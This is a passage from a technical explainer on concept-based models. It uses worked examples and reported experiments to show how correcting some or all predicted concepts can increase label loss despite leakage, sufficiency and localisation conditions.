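*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* uses "benign" in a second sense, to mean a limited amount of information about the input that the designers deliberately add to fixed concept vectors. Meeting that definition does not establish sufficiency or localisation.

### Harm when both conditions hold

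In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting concepts can increase the label loss by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

Their proof constructs an example with an annotated concept c and an unannotated bit u, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The numeric label is y = c + bu, where b > 1. The concept output ĉ is wrong with probability p, and the residue is R = ĉ XOR u. The predictor can therefore recover u as ĉ XOR R, and it predicts ĉ + b(ĉ XOR R).

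Suppose b = 10 and an image has c = 1 and u = 0, so its label is 1. Suppose also that the model wrongly outputs ĉ = 0.

1. The residue is 0 XOR 0 = 0.
2. The prediction is 0 + 10 × 0 = 0, so the squared error is 1.
3. A person corrects ĉ to 1, but the residue stays at 0.
4. The predictor now recovers u as 1 XOR 0 = 1 and predicts 1 + 10 = 11. The squared error is 100.

The correction fixed the concept but made the decoding of u less accurate. If p is 0.01, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. In general it rises by (b² − 1)p, which is unbounded because b can be any size. Localisation is exact, with 1 bit on each side, and the residue is only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. CTL is 0 for ĉ, so it does not detect the problem.

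The harm is unlimited only because it is measured as squared error on a label with an unlimited range. Raising b also spreads out the labels, so the harm never exceeds 4p times their variance, or 4% of it here. If the four possible values of y are treated as classes, correction neither harms nor helps, because the model is wrong on the same 1% of images before and after. Those are the images that correction should fix. The intervention score would nonetheless be excellent, at 0.50 − 0.99 = −0.49, because a predictor that knows only c has to guess u.

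The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it doesn't show that large losses of accuracy are likely. Storing u in the residue would remove the problem, and the extra loss term rewards that change. This is consistent with the same paper's experiments, in which the term eliminated the average harm from full correction.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

Evaluations often correct every concept under ideal conditions, as Alshami and colleagues point out, and the intervention score does so by definition, but few users would check all 112 attributes of a bird. Galliamov and colleagues found that hard models started with far lower accuracy than their own models and improved slowly with the first few corrections, especially on AwA2, but reached high accuracy after many. Those hard models would have an intervention score of 0. *Measuring What Matters* comes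 closer to practical use by limiting the number of corrections and comparing the resulting accuracy with that of a model without concepts.

Partial correction can also do harm when full correction does not. Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB with 80 sets of 50 concepts. They trained three hybrid models on each set and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In ordinary hybrid models, full correction raised the label loss by 0.0198 on average. In models trained with the extra loss term for full correction, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was still higher at some intermediate point than with no correction.

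They then added a second term that penalises any rise in the label loss when one more concept is corrected. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average largest rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while label accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions. The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts even the smallest rise at any of 49 intermediate points. Both full and partial correction did more harm in models trained on less complete concept sets.

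Verghese and colleagues attribute partial harm to combinations of values that were absent from the label predictor's training, and note that these can arise even with a complete concept set. Partial harm can also occur without leakage, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the label is c₁ XOR c₂ for two independent, balanced concepts, and the model outputs hard bits. On a random 10% of images, it gets both concepts wrong. Flipping both bits leaves their XOR unchanged, so the predicted label is always right. Correcting only the first concept makes the predicted label wrong on those images, and correcting the second as well makes it right again.

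CTL, ICL, conditional leakage and the intervention score are all 0 for this model. OIS is 0.14 only because of the concept errors, and it would be the same if the errors in the two concepts were unrelated. The model would pass a threshold on any leakage score, even combined with a test of full correction, although it gives a wrong answer whenever someone corrects only one of its mistakes.
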